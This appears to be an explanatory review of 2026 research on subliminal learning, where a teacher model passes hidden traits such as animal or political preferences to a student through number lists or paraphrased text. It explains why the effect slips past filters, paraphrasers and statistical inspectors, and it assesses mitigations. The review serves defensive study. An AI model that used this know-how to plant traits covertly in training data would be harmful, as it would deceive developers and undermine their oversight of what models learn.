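Here d is the teacher's change in weights, s is the student's, and η is a positive step size. The matrix J describes how strongly each weight affects the outputs the student imitates, so J d is the change the teacher's training made to those outputs. If those outputs changed at all, the right-hand side is positive and the student's weights move partly in the same direction as the teacher's. Moving in that direction gave the teacher the trait, so the student acquires some of it too.

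A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the student's starting weights matter. Suppose a alone determines the strength of the model's preference for owls, and the model outputs the number a + b. The teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0, and then training raises the teacher's a to 0.1. The teacher now outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. Training the student to match the teacher raises both of the student's weights, which increases its preference for owls. If the student instead starts with a = 0 and b = 0.3, its output of 0.3 is too high, so training lowers both weights and reduces its preference for owls.

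The theorem doesn't cover real training, which takes thousands of steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training on a small experiment that Cloud and colleagues designed. The teacher and student are identical networks with 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student then learns to match the teacher's three unassigned outputs on images of random noise, so it never trains on a digit or a label.

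Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of handwritten digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training steps pointed only very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects added up. When the researchers removed the part of each step that lay in this direction, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

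*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of meaningless outputs limits how many of the teacher's learned features can pass to the student. In this experiment, a narrower channel therefore carries less of the teacher's ability.

In language models, the student seems to copy a shift in the teacher's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activity in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's similarly. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Such a shift also alters the numbers in ways specific to one model, which would explain why other models usually can't pick up the trait from them.

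### When the starting weights differ

In the digit experiment, adding a teacher with different starting weights greatly reduced how well the student learned to recognise digits. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that a student recognised 64.3% of digits after copying one teacher with the same starting weights, but only 34.8% after copying the averaged outputs of that teacher and one with different starting weights. With five teachers, the figure fell to 19.8%. The averaged outputs still contained information about the digits, but the student could no longer make much use of it.

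Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from a teacher language model to a student through numbers only if both had the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) qualify this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, that differ in starting weights, the order of the original training data, or both. They trained thousands of students with varied settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student.

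| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |

Transfer was usually much weaker when the teacher and student started from different weights, but it was still possible. The strongest transfers between such models often followed unusually long training that also damaged the student's language, so they may overstate the practical risk.

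The protection largely disappeared when the students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even where the text mentions no animal. In one pairing of different-sized models, excluding animal names from training eliminated almost all of the transfer.

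Ordinary prose can also carry a trait between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues transferred positive sentiment toward subjects such as New York City and Catholicism through normal-looking text. Gisler and colleagues point out that some associations with the subject remained in that text after filtering, so a better filter might have caught them.

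*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, describes a theory that could explain such cases. Each example makes the trait only very slightly more likely, but thousands of examples have effects in the same direction, and these add up. If different models represent questions and answers in similar ways, the combined effect can pass the trait to a student that has never shared weights with the teacher.

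### Which data carry the trait

A few tokens in the number lists seem to account for most of the trait's transfer. A teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write the same thing at most positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that ignoring the rare positions where the teachers would differ removes most of the effect.

Filtering out those positions is harder in practice, because finding them requires comparing teachers with other traits, and a developer who doesn't know what to look for may not have suitable teachers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) instead tested methods that estimate how much each example influenced the student. Removing as little as 10% of the examples sometimes undid much of the effect, but not consistently.

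Results differ on whether the order of the numbers matters. In GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the numbers across the whole dataset sharply reduced transfer. Tang and colleagues built lists of random numbers, matching only how often the teacher used each number. Training on these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found that one-digit numbers carried more of the trait than three-digit numbers for nearly every animal, perhaps because the teacher's preference was concentrated in fewer tokens. Van der Weijden et al. had expected the shorter numbers to carry less of it.

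Ten three-digit numbers can hold almost 100 bits and ten single digits about 33, so the researchers had cut the capacity of each example by two-thirds. But the student trained on 10,000 examples, which could still hold about 332,000 bits in total, and identifying one of the ten animals in the test takes only 3.3 bits. A developer who limits capacity to protect a student has to count the capacity of the whole dataset, and any dataset large enough to teach something useful will have more than enough to carry a trait like this.

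### Paraphrasing the data

Paraphrasing filtered training data has had mixed results in stopping traits from passing through it, even though paraphrasing removes most messages hidden in the wording of a model's reasoning. The results depend on the paraphraser.

Gisler and colleagues had the biased teacher paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for wolves and elephants were below 3 points, and the effect for owls could have been due to chance.

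The meaning of the sentences made little difference to whether the trait passed on. When a teacher model biased toward dolphins paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies", the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A developer who cleans a dataset with a biased copy of the student model could therefore add a trait that the original text lacked.

An unbiased paraphraser avoids that problem but may not remove a trait already in the data. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that paraphrasing largely preserved a bias in filtered ordinary text.

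### Failures to replicate

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and found the largest effects with politicians. After training on number lists from a teacher with a preference for Trump, the student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. However, students named some animals less often after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with any trait.

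Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The size of the correction depends on a setting called the rank. The effect appeared at middling ranks but not when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on whether the test used the same standing instructions as the training. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with those instructions but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

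*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) found that the first result came from using the same learning rate throughout and too little data. With tuned settings and up to a million examples, students acquired the trait at every rank and when all their weights were trained. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when training all of Pythia's weights. The effect therefore also occurs outside LoRA, but it is hard to predict because it depends on the model, the trait and the context.

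### Changing the inspector or the receiver

Filters remove content that has a recognisable meaning, but a student with the same starting weights as the teacher also responds to patterns that mean nothing to a reader. The data may therefore be unsafe for that student even if an inspection finds nothing wrong. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that a simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from a neutral teacher's, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5.

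Inspectors can do better if they use a model that shares the relevant structure. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for instructions that would explain a dataset, and these instructions can reveal the hidden trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies traits from the changes in the student's weights, without the data. Asking the student questions is less reliable. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never named cats during the first thousand training steps, although the probability it assigned to the word was already rising.

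Developers can also change how the student learns. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised students for moving away from the original model's behaviour early in training, then gradually relaxed the penalty. This greatly reduced the transfer of traits while preserving most of what the students were meant to learn, and worked better than paraphrasing. In the digit experiment, however, Kitkana and Arora found that a similar penalty lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Other ways of limiting how far a student moves from the original model may even increase transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats low-rank LoRA as such a limit and finds stronger transfer at low ranks.

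Choosing a student with a different base model addresses the cause more directly and usually greatly weakens transfer through numbers. But transfer between two models can differ by direction. When Tang and colleagues used token probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, yet acquired little from any of them. A developer who switches base models would need to test the specific teacher and student in those roles, using the intended training method.
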